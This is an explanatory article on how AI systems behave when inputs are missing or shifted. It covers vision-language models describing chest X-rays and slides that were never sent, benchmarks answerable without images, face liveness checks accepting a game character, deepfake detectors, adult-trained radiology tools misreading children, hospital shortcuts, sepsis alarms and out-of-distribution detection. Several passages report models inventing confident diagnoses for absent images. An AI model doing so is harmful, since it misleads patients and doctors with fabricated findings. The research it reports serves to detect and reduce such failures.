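Some of these answers were about people who did not exist. When asked to count a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro said there were 98 people in the image. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report that found no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray nobody had sent. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The researchers used GPT-5 to judge the answers, including its own. It checked only whether an answer mentioned the missing picture or expressed doubt, so it would have counted a refusal on other grounds as a mirage and missed an invented description that contained a cautious phrase. The exact percentages therefore depend on the judge, but the printed examples clearly show that the models invent detailed descriptions of missing pictures.

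Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about an imaginary chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin mole, 200 times each, to see which diagnoses it gave. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diseases together far outnumbered healthy results. The diseases included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers, which need urgent treatment. This is the reverse of the "No Finding" problem, in which a program labels a sick patient healthy because the disease is not on its list.

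The bias may arise because people seldom write at length about normal scans, so a model that has learned from text associates a question about a diagnosis with disease. The prompt also stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have pushed the model towards naming one. The result shows what can happen when an app reports an attachment that was lost in transit, but it does not give the rate for ordinary conversations. Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' own chat apps detected missing pictures more often than the same models did through developer interfaces. Mentioning an attachment removed most of that advantage.

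### High marks without looking

If a model can describe a scan without seeing it, it may also be able to pass an exam on scans. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the pictures, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without pictures ÷ accuracy with pictures

Each model's average score was between 70% and 80%, and medical tests had the highest scores. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without pictures and 61.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 71%.

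This measure overstates how much the models worked out from the text, because it counts lucky guesses. MicroVQA questions have five options, so blind guessing gets about 20% right. Subtracting those 20 points leaves GPT-5.1 with 23.8 points from the text alone and 41.5 with the pictures, so the ratio falls from 71% to 57%. The correction would be larger for tests with yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets half right. But 57% is still far too high for a test meant to measure vision.

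In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, the largest public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every leading vision-language model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did so by learning patterns in the wording of the questions and answers. For example, if "fluid around the lungs" were the right option in most questions that offered it, a model could learn to choose it every time.

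The comparison favoured the small model, which had been trained on similar questions. A radiologist who had studied 100,000 of them might also have noticed the patterns. The model's win is therefore not evidence that it could diagnose patients. It does show that a high score on such a test does not guarantee that a model used the X-ray, which matters to hospitals that choose software by its scores.

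Asadi and colleagues tried to fix the tests by removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of them correctly when given the pictures. That is below the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that the fix goes too far. GPT-5.1 had already got all the remaining questions wrong without the picture, including some where a tempting wrong answer had misled it. Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are suitable only for comparing the models used to remove questions. They also say they are not claiming that models never use images.

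The newest models in the study date from 2025, so its rates may not hold for current ones. Later work has found the same behaviour more widely. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 examples with relevant, unrelated, blank or random pictures. Depending on the model, 57.3% to 75.0% of the answers that should have been withheld were mirages.

Miah's remedy uses a separate program to decide whether to release an answer. The program runs the picture through CLIP, the model that compares pictures with texts, and measures how well parts of the picture match the question at each stage of processing. For a relevant picture, the match should strengthen from the early stages to the late ones. With this filter, the mirage rate fell to 7.5%. The filter correctly classified 83.5% of inputs as relevant, unrelated or blank.

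Another remedy is to ask the question twice, with and without the picture, and compare the answers. If they are the same, the picture probably made no difference. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart scans that used such comparisons had no mirages left and diagnosed as accurately as before. But the comparison can mislead in the common case where most patients have healthy hearts, because a model may guess "normal" without a scan and also correctly find "normal" after examining one.

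### Faces on a screen

People hold up photographs and masks to fool the cameras used in identity checks, so designers have long had to consider that nobody might be there. A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor. Some checks require the user to move, which a printed photograph cannot do. Others examine features such as skin texture, the depth of the face or the way light falls on it.

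Such a check can fail by accepting a fake or by refusing a real person. In ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these checks, the share of fakes accepted is called the attack presentation classification error rate, and the share of real people refused is called the bona fide presentation classification error rate. Moving the threshold for acceptance lowers one and raises the other. Suppose a site runs 100,000 checks, of which 1,000 involve fakes, and its software accepts 5% of fakes and refuses 2% of real people. It accepts 50 fakes and refuses 950, but it also refuses 1,980 real users, so about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes.

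The standard measures the first rate, the share of fakes accepted, separately for each kind of fake because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a check accepts 5 of 1,000 printed photographs, 25 of 1,000 masks and 300 of 1,000 fakes of a new kind, the average of the three rates is 11%. An attacker who learns which kind works best will use only that one and succeed 30% of the time. A toilet roll isn't designed to resemble a wrist, but people who attack a face check keep looking for fakes it will accept.

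In July 2025, the United Kingdom began requiring age checks on many websites, and within days users reported that some checks had accepted a video game character. The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2* (2025) identifies these as the checks on Reddit and Discord, which used the providers Persona and k-ID. The character reportedly failed the check on Bluesky, which used a different provider, Yoti.

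These accounts come from users who posted their successes, so they give no error rate for any provider, and a single reported failure does not prove that Yoti's check was better in general. The character has the face of an adult actor, Norman Reedus, so an age estimate of over 18 was reasonable for that face. The checks' mistake was to accept the character as a living person. Discord's check also misjudged a living person's age. TechRadar's *Gamers are getting around Discord's new UK age verification tools* reports that it classified the article's reporter as a young teenager when he used his own face.

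A deepfake, a video or picture of a person that software has made or altered, is harder to reject. Most detectors learn from real and fake videos. The programs that make fakes leave faint traces, such as regular patterns in the pixels or odd edges around the mouth, and a detector can score well by learning the traces of the programs in its training set. A new program leaves different traces. The right label is still "fake", so this is a covariate shift, and it recurs whenever somebody releases a better program.

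*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested existing open-source detectors on fakes circulating on the internet in 2024. Their AUROC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. A drop of that size leaves a detector that had scored close to 1 little better than guessing. Commercial detectors and open-source detectors further trained on the new examples did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts.

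Some researchers hoped to avoid this race by looking for a sign of life that generators would not include. A heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the face, just as it changes the light reflected from a wrist, and an ordinary camera can record the change in the face. Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2020) built a detector called *FakeCatcher* on the idea that fake faces lack a consistent heartbeat signal.

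Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) found in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* that detectors can no longer rely on a missing pulse to identify deepfakes. Many deepfakes put one person's face onto a video of somebody else, and the heartbeat of the person in the original video can carry over unintentionally. A pulse in a video is therefore evidence that a living person was filmed, but not necessarily the person shown. Seibold and colleagues suggest that detectors could instead examine how blood flow differs between parts of the face, which current fakes may not reproduce.

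### Adding "nobody" to the answers

Demirel and colleagues tested what happens when a system is trained without examples of an unworn watch. They put a smartwatch on 20 healthy volunteers, stopped the blood flow to the wrist with a cuff for up to five minutes, and confirmed with ultrasound that it had stopped. They also recorded about four hours of data from unworn watches. Their model chose between three labels: pulse present, pulse lost and watch not worn. They then retrained it without the recordings of unworn watches and tested it on all the data, including those recordings.

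| Training data | Sensitivity to a lost pulse | Specificity | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cases | 92.8% | 97.1% | 1.0 |
| No unworn watches | 76.3% | 80.6% | 4.4 |

The extra false alarms are expected, because the model has to fit an empty strap into one of the other two categories. It is less clear why the model also missed more real losses of pulse, since those recordings had not changed. The false alarm rates also call for some caution. A specificity of 97.1% on the 34,698 short recordings without a lost pulse would mean about 1,000 errors in 20 hours, or 50 an hour, so the reported rate of 1.0 must count something other than single recordings.

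Vision-language models have the same gap in their training that closed-set classifiers have with "none of the above". *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the usual training data contain no examples with missing or mismatched pictures, so training never penalises a model for answering without a matching picture. The model then responds as if it had filled in the picture from the question.

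The researchers trained models to match questions with the right pictures and to decline to answer when a picture didn't fit the question. They then tested the models with blank pictures and with genuine pictures of the right kind that belonged to another question. Across ten base models, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages from blank pictures disappeared. The remaining ones came from the genuine but mismatched pictures, as when a hospital attaches one patient's X-ray to another patient's file. The training also made the models sometimes decline to answer questions about good pictures.

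A "nobody" label, like the "other" label described earlier, helps only with the kinds of things in its training examples. Face checks had such a label from the start, and some still accepted the game character.

A system can detect some absences without a learned label. An ordinary program can count the attached files before passing a question to the model, and stop if there are none. LeBoeuf notes that an electrocardiogram, which measures the heart's electrical signals, gives no reading unless something conducts electricity between its electrodes, so a dry toilet roll cannot produce one. Such checks take little effort to run and are easy to test, but they establish only that a file arrived or a circuit closed. The file may still be blank, and objects such as bananas also conduct electricity.

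## Does a learned idea of health hold for other patients and other times?

Even with a real patient's scan, a program's result depends on the patients it learned from. A program trained on a few years of adult scans from one hospital in Spain has learned how healthy adults there look on that hospital's machines. Doctors may then use it on a baby, in another country or during an epidemic. Children are the clearest test, because doctors already know how a healthy child's chest differs from an adult's.

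### Children's hearts

Radiologists judge the size of a heart on a chest X-ray by the cardiothoracic ratio:

cardiothoracic ratio = width of the heart ÷ width of the chest

Children have larger hearts relative to their chests than adults do. The normal ratio of heart width to chest width is below 50% in adults but below 60% in newborns, according to Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*. If a newborn's heart is 5.5 cm wide and the chest is 10 cm wide, the ratio is 55%, which is healthy. An adult with the same ratio has cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. A program trained only on adults had no examples from which to learn the newborn limit.

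In the preprint *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this difference. They trained four networks to recognise enlarged hearts, each on a different collection of mostly adult X-rays from Vietnam, Spain or one of two US institutions. They chose each network's threshold using X-rays from its own collection, then ran the networks on X-rays of healthy children aged up to ten from a children's hospital in Vietnam, so every enlarged heart the networks reported was a false alarm.

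The networks gave more false alarms the younger the children were, whichever collection they had trained on. The correlation between age and the false alarm rate was −0.928, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decrease. Among healthy adults, the false alarm rate showed no consistent pattern with age.

A correlation measures how regular a pattern is, so a false alarm rate that climbs from 1% to 3% as children get younger could give the same correlation as one that climbs from 10% to 80%. But differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain the pattern, because all the children came from the same one. The rates for the youngest children also stayed high after Erdman and colleagues adjusted the contrast of the images, which leaves anatomy as the most likely explanation.

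If a program received only the ratio, the move from adults to newborns would be a concept shift, because a ratio of 55% indicates an enlarged heart in an adult but a healthy one in a newborn. A whole X-ray also shows the bones, which let a radiologist tell a baby from an adult, so the correct label for each image stays the same and the move is a covariate shift. A model could therefore learn both limits from X-rays alone if its training data included enough children.

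Public collections of medical images include very few children. Erdman and colleagues reviewed 180 collections, and in the 117 with enough information about age, children made up 4,558 of 489,743 patients, or 0.9%. By comparison, children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US healthcare systems. In the public collections, adult X-rays outnumber children's by 47 to 1, and 70% of the children's X-rays come from a single collection for estimating bone age, which doesn't help a model learn about hearts. Sixteen of the collections reused images from older ones, and eight of those left out patient ages that the older ones had recorded, which hides the shortage of children.

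### Adult software in two children's clinics

Shin and colleagues tested Lunit INSIGHT, a commercial product developed only for adults, on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 0 to 18. The X-rays were taken at a Korean hospital over three months, and a radiologist had found something wrong in 347 of them.

| X-rays and findings counted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were true |
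|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67.2% | 91.1% | 57.7% |
| Without enlarged hearts | 65.4% | 93.9% | 65.8% |
| Without enlarged hearts or children aged two or under | 86.4% | 97.9% | 79.7% |

Ignoring enlarged hearts removed many false alarms but slightly lowered sensitivity. The rise to 86.4% came from leaving out the youngest children. Even with enlarged hearts ignored, the software misread about a quarter of the X-rays of children aged two or under, compared with about 3% of the rest.

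Part of the reason is the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone that is large in infants. In a healthy four-month-old girl, the software marked the thymus as a nodule and as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and gave it an abnormality score of 88%. The software found 18 of the 20 enlarged hearts, but only about one in nine of the hearts it flagged as enlarged really was.

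The software did much better on pneumothorax (air leaking between the lung and the chest wall), detecting 98.5% of the 67 cases with a specificity of 99.6%. All these results may be somewhat inflated, because the radiologist who decided the right answers could see the software's output.

Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested the same product on 958 children aged 2 to 14 in Freiburg, Germany. The AUROC was 0.91 for ages 2 to 6 and 0.96 for ages 7 to 14. The software caught nearly the same share of ill children in both groups, 88% and 86%, but wrongly flagged 26% of the healthy younger children and about 10% of the healthy older ones.

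The product gives each finding a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm above 15, a threshold its maker chose for adults. Agarwal and colleagues found that a threshold of 44.5 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in children.

| Threshold | Ill children missed, of 200 | Healthy children flagged, of 758 | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 134 | 57% |
| 44.5 | 40 | about 58 | about 73% |

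The new threshold avoids about 76 false alarms but misses 15 more ill children. That might suit a hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray, but it would be riskier in a clinic without a radiologist. The results probably overstate how well the new threshold works, because Agarwal and colleagues chose and tested it on the same children. Lunit gave technical support and is listed as an author affiliation, though according to the paper, the company had no part in the design or analysis.

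Changing the threshold cannot correct the order in which software ranks patients. A healthy thymus with a score of 88 exceeds both thresholds, and a threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude many real cases of pneumonia. The software has to learn what a thymus looks like to avoid that mistake.

Other products have similar problems. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies of adult-trained tools, and 18 of the studies reported worse results in children. Sensitivity to lung nodules fell from 68–100% in adults to 26–68% in children. Results were consistently worst for children aged two or under. Some of the studies tested the same children, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of studies suggests.

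Software can also make the opposite mistake about a child's heart. In *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, an X-ray of a baby boy with a large amount of fluid around his heart. The outline of the heart was greatly enlarged, but the model reported a normal heart size and clear lungs. In another case, it identified an object stuck in a child's gullet on an upright X-ray but missed it when the child was lying down and slightly turned.

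These are selected cases, so they don't show how often MedGemma fails. MedGemma had answered 83% of ReXVQA questions correctly, but a text-only model also did well on that test, so the score was poor evidence that MedGemma could read this baby's scan.

Training on children does not guarantee good results either. Muringathuparambil and colleagues report that CAD4Kids, a program designed for children, detected pneumonia with 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity at a large hospital. Its performance varied between groups of children, including between those who had been exposed to HIV and those who had not.

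### How a model can recognise the hospital

Adults have much the same anatomy wherever they are treated, so moving a model between hospitals should be easier than moving it from adults to babies. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested models across hospitals using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each model on X-rays not used in training. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

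| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on the mixed test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The mixed score was higher because the model could use the hospital to help predict pneumonia, which was labelled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's.

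We can calculate this advantage from the pairs of ill and healthy patients that AUROC compares. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test come from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays come from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. It ranks a pair correctly when the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH, which happens in about 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both patients come from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half. The total is about 0.86, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured for a ranking of this kind.

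The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. Cutting out the markers would not solve the problem. When they divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

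A model for a single hospital can learn similar shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

To test whether models rely on such differences, the researchers built training sets with the same size and overall pneumonia rate, changing only how the cases were divided between NIH and Mount Sinai. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each hospital, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The effect was similar when nearly all the cases came from NIH instead.

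This is strong evidence that the shortcut caused the difference, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because they included cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The results also give some support to training on data from more hospitals. The model trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in accuracy from its own mixed test to the Indiana test, but it still scored highest in Indiana. Engineers who add a hospital can keep that benefit and weaken the shortcut by making the disease equally common in each site's training data.

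### COVID-19 and X-rays from separate sources

When COVID-19 appeared, researchers had few X-rays of people with the disease. Many teams got these X-rays from one source and X-rays of people without the disease from another, so any difference between the sources, such as the style of the markers, predicted the disease perfectly in the training data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation. They trained models on 408 COVID-19 X-rays, taken from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. The models did well on X-rays from these sources that were not used in training, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

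DeGrave and colleagues then altered X-rays to find out what the models used. They swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and an X-ray of a patient without it. The marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the model's odds that the patient was infected more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the shoulders up to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently.

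Another program learned to make X-rays of patients without COVID-19 look like X-rays of patients with it. It added cloudiness to the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also changed the images' markers and borders. The collections therefore differed in both real signs of disease and shortcuts.

A concept shift could also have explained the drop. X-rays in scientific papers usually show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the other collection, even though the Spanish patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

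Testing at a new hospital does not reveal every shortcut. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that recognises a patient's sex will do better than chance at both. In a more dangerous example from Zech and colleagues, a model may learn to detect a pneumothorax by looking for the chest tube that doctors often use to treat it. Such a model could score well on stored X-rays from any hospital and still miss the condition in an untreated emergency patient.

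### How much accuracy models lose elsewhere

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Seventy of them (81%) did worse on that data than on data from the original source. About half would have done worse by chance alone. Scores fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 49% of the algorithms, and by at least 0.10 for 24%.

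Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average loss of 6% in 77 studies. Results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less. The loss is usually modest, but a hospital can't tell from the average whether its own product is one of the severe cases. Only 31% of the studies in that review had tested on any outside data.

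Some systems have kept their accuracy in new places. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of programs that look for age-related macular degeneration in retinal photographs, found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 94% in studies with outside testing, compared with 90% and 91% in those without. Results were also similar in richer and poorer countries, although only three of the 14 studies came from poorer ones. The review compared different programs with each other, so it is weaker evidence than following one program from hospital to hospital.

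*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* gives results for three models on both their original data and new data. A model for brain scans had an accuracy of 96.4% on the data used to develop it and 98.2% at a hospital in Jammu, India. The AUROC of a model for voice recordings fell from 0.98 to 0.78 when it was tested on other groups of speakers. The balanced accuracy of a model for movement and handwriting fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training.

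These examples suggest that a model transfers more easily when the sign of disease looks similar everywhere. The retina has the same basic structure in every country. Escaped air looks similar in a child's chest and an adult's, which may explain the good results for pneumothorax. A voice recording, by contrast, also depends on the speaker's language, which is unrelated to Parkinson's disease.

This explanation is tentative. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a smaller loss and found none. A model may also score well at a new hospital because it uses a shortcut that works at both places. The Parkinson's review includes a model for brain activity recordings that was 99.7% accurate on its original data and 99.9% accurate on outside data. A result this close to perfect needs to be checked for shared shortcuts before doctors rely on it.

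### A sepsis alarm before and after local tuning

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a program that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each hospital patient. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports the results as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. In 1,000 such stays, 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would catch about 23 of them, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

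Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A program can predict which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis and still be poor at predicting which patients will have it.

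The program also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this input can work like the chest tube in the pneumothorax example. It improves the score on past records but does little to warn doctors about a patient they have overlooked.

In tests at other hospitals, the first version of the sepsis model had AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

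In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The old version ran silently alongside it, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site.

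| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Local tuning may explain much of the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its methods, so the study cannot separate these causes. Even after tuning, the meaning of a given score varied between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

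Most alarms were still false, as usually happens when a condition is rare. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, and the program could not have helped them. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the old one.

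### When a new disease arrives

The four health systems collected their data between August 2023 and March 2025, and sepsis was about as common as in their earlier records. The results therefore show how well the new version works in fairly stable conditions, but not how well it would work in a sudden epidemic.

COVID-19 was a harder test for this kind of software because it brought several shifts at once. The first Epic version dates from 2018, so its training data contained no COVID-19 patients. Their arrival was a new-class shift for any program that had learned to tell sepsis from the other illnesses seen before the pandemic. Many of them had fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, which also occur in sepsis. Hospitals also postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the mix of inputs changed even among people without COVID-19.

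The correct sepsis label also became less certain. A patient whose organs fail because of a virus can have sepsis under the 2016 definition. But Wong and colleagues identified suspected infections from records of antibiotics and laboratory cultures, as hospital researchers often do. If doctors learn that a new disease is viral and prescribe fewer antibiotics, patients who are just as ill will be less likely to meet that rule.

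Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its program flags 10% of them. An epidemic then replaces 200 of these patients with people who have the new disease, and the program flags 60% of those. The number of flagged patients rises from 100 to 200. If most of the new patients are developing organ failure, the program is giving useful warnings about a disease it wasn't trained on. If most have only a fever and will recover, it has added more than 100 false alarms. The hospital could return to 100 alarms by raising the threshold, but the program might then miss patients with bacterial sepsis whom it used to catch. To choose a threshold safely, doctors would have to check how many of a sample of flagged patients have sepsis.

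## Can a model notice that its inputs have changed?

Doctors can discover that an epidemic has made a program's alarms less reliable by checking a sample of them, but first somebody has to suspect a problem. Two kinds of software can alert people to one. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, so it could hold back a single strange X-ray. A drift monitor compares a batch of recent inputs with an older batch, so it could warn a hospital that its patients or scanners have changed.

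### What the scores measure

Most out-of-distribution detectors use either the features inside a classifier or its uncertainty about the label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither one measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier learns whatever separates its own categories, and training doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

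In one experiment, a network trained on small pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Fur or a face would be enough to tell cats from vehicles, so the network had not needed to learn how cats differ from other animals. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each label, separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

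Scores based on uncertainty have a different weakness, because a classifier can be uncertain about familiar pictures and confident about unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a cup fits several ImageNet labels, so a classifier splits its probability among them even though the picture is familiar. The AUROC for telling such pictures from new categories was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, as about familiar pictures. Across 14 large models and several test sets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, these scores accepted more than 60% of outliers on average.

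Li and colleagues also tested how much a better score could improve detection. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which no real detector gets, and treated its result as the best that any score based on those features could achieve. Even with features from the largest model they tried, which had trained on pictures from across the internet, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest test. Existing detectors scored well below the classifier, so they could improve, but much of the gap came from not knowing which features to use. The features that worked best for detecting one set of outliers made detection worse for others.

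An obvious alternative is to ignore the labels and train a model to estimate how common each kind of input is. But an input can be rare among familiar data without being likely to come from elsewhere. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Among familiar inputs, readings of 2 and −2 are equally rare. The ratio that matters is

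chance of this reading among unfamiliar inputs ÷ chance among familiar inputs = e^(2 × reading − 2)

The ratio of the outlier density to the familiar density is about 7.4 for a reading of 2 and about 0.0025 for a reading of −2. A model that uses only the familiar curve gives both readings the same score, although the first is a strong sign of an outlier and the second is strong evidence against one.

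Adding a label for "anything else" helped only with outliers similar to those in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every category equal probability when shown sample outliers, improved detection on most tests of new categories. But it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. An engineer who uses it to make a detector less confident about mannequins should therefore check whether the detector has also become less confident about pedestrians in fog.

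The dog experiment is an extreme case because a network can learn to assign three labels without learning much about animals. Li and colleagues accept that training on many categories generally improves detection. Their argument is strongest for medical programs, which often have only a few labels.

### What theorists have proved

A detector that fails today's tests might still succeed with enough training data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues examine when more data can be expected to help. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some training procedure, using only familiar examples, gets ever closer to the best achievable result as the number of those examples grows. The same procedure must succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

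A model provably cannot learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general when they can overlap with familiar ones. For example, suppose half of the pedestrians in a training set wear coats. In one town, all the shop mannequins wear coats and look exactly like pedestrians in coats. In another town, no mannequins wear coats, and they look exactly like pedestrians without coats.

| Which pedestrians the detector rates as more familiar | AUROC, mannequins in coats | AUROC, mannequins without coats |
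|---|---|---|
| Those without coats | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Those with coats | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Both the same | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best possible result in either town is 0.75, but no single rating gives that result in both. A million more pictures of pedestrians would not help, because they contain no information about the mannequins.

Detection can be unlearnable even without any overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors built from one standard kind of neural network, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

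Detection is learnable, however, when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. A chest X-ray program could therefore learn to reject holiday photographs, but a chest X-ray showing a disease absent from its training data is much closer to the cases where detection cannot be learned. The theory also supports several existing methods, including the softmax share and the energy score, under suitable conditions. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

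Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish between uniform learning, in which one number of training examples is enough for every case, and non-uniform learning, in which the number can vary from case to case. Several of the impossible cases become possible under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. However, if the number of examples depends on a case that nobody can identify in advance, an engineer may not know when the training set is large enough.

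### Detectors that react to the wrong change

Tests of detectors often mix two kinds of shift: new categories and changes in how the pictures look. If the familiar pictures come from one website and the new categories from another, a detector can score well by noticing differences in lighting or image quality. To separate the two shifts, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set of 31,807 pictures of 637 new categories, taken from the same larger collection as the standard ImageNet pictures. They left out categories that overlapped with the old ones, such as frozen desserts, which include ice cream, and aqualungs, which nearly always appear on scuba divers.

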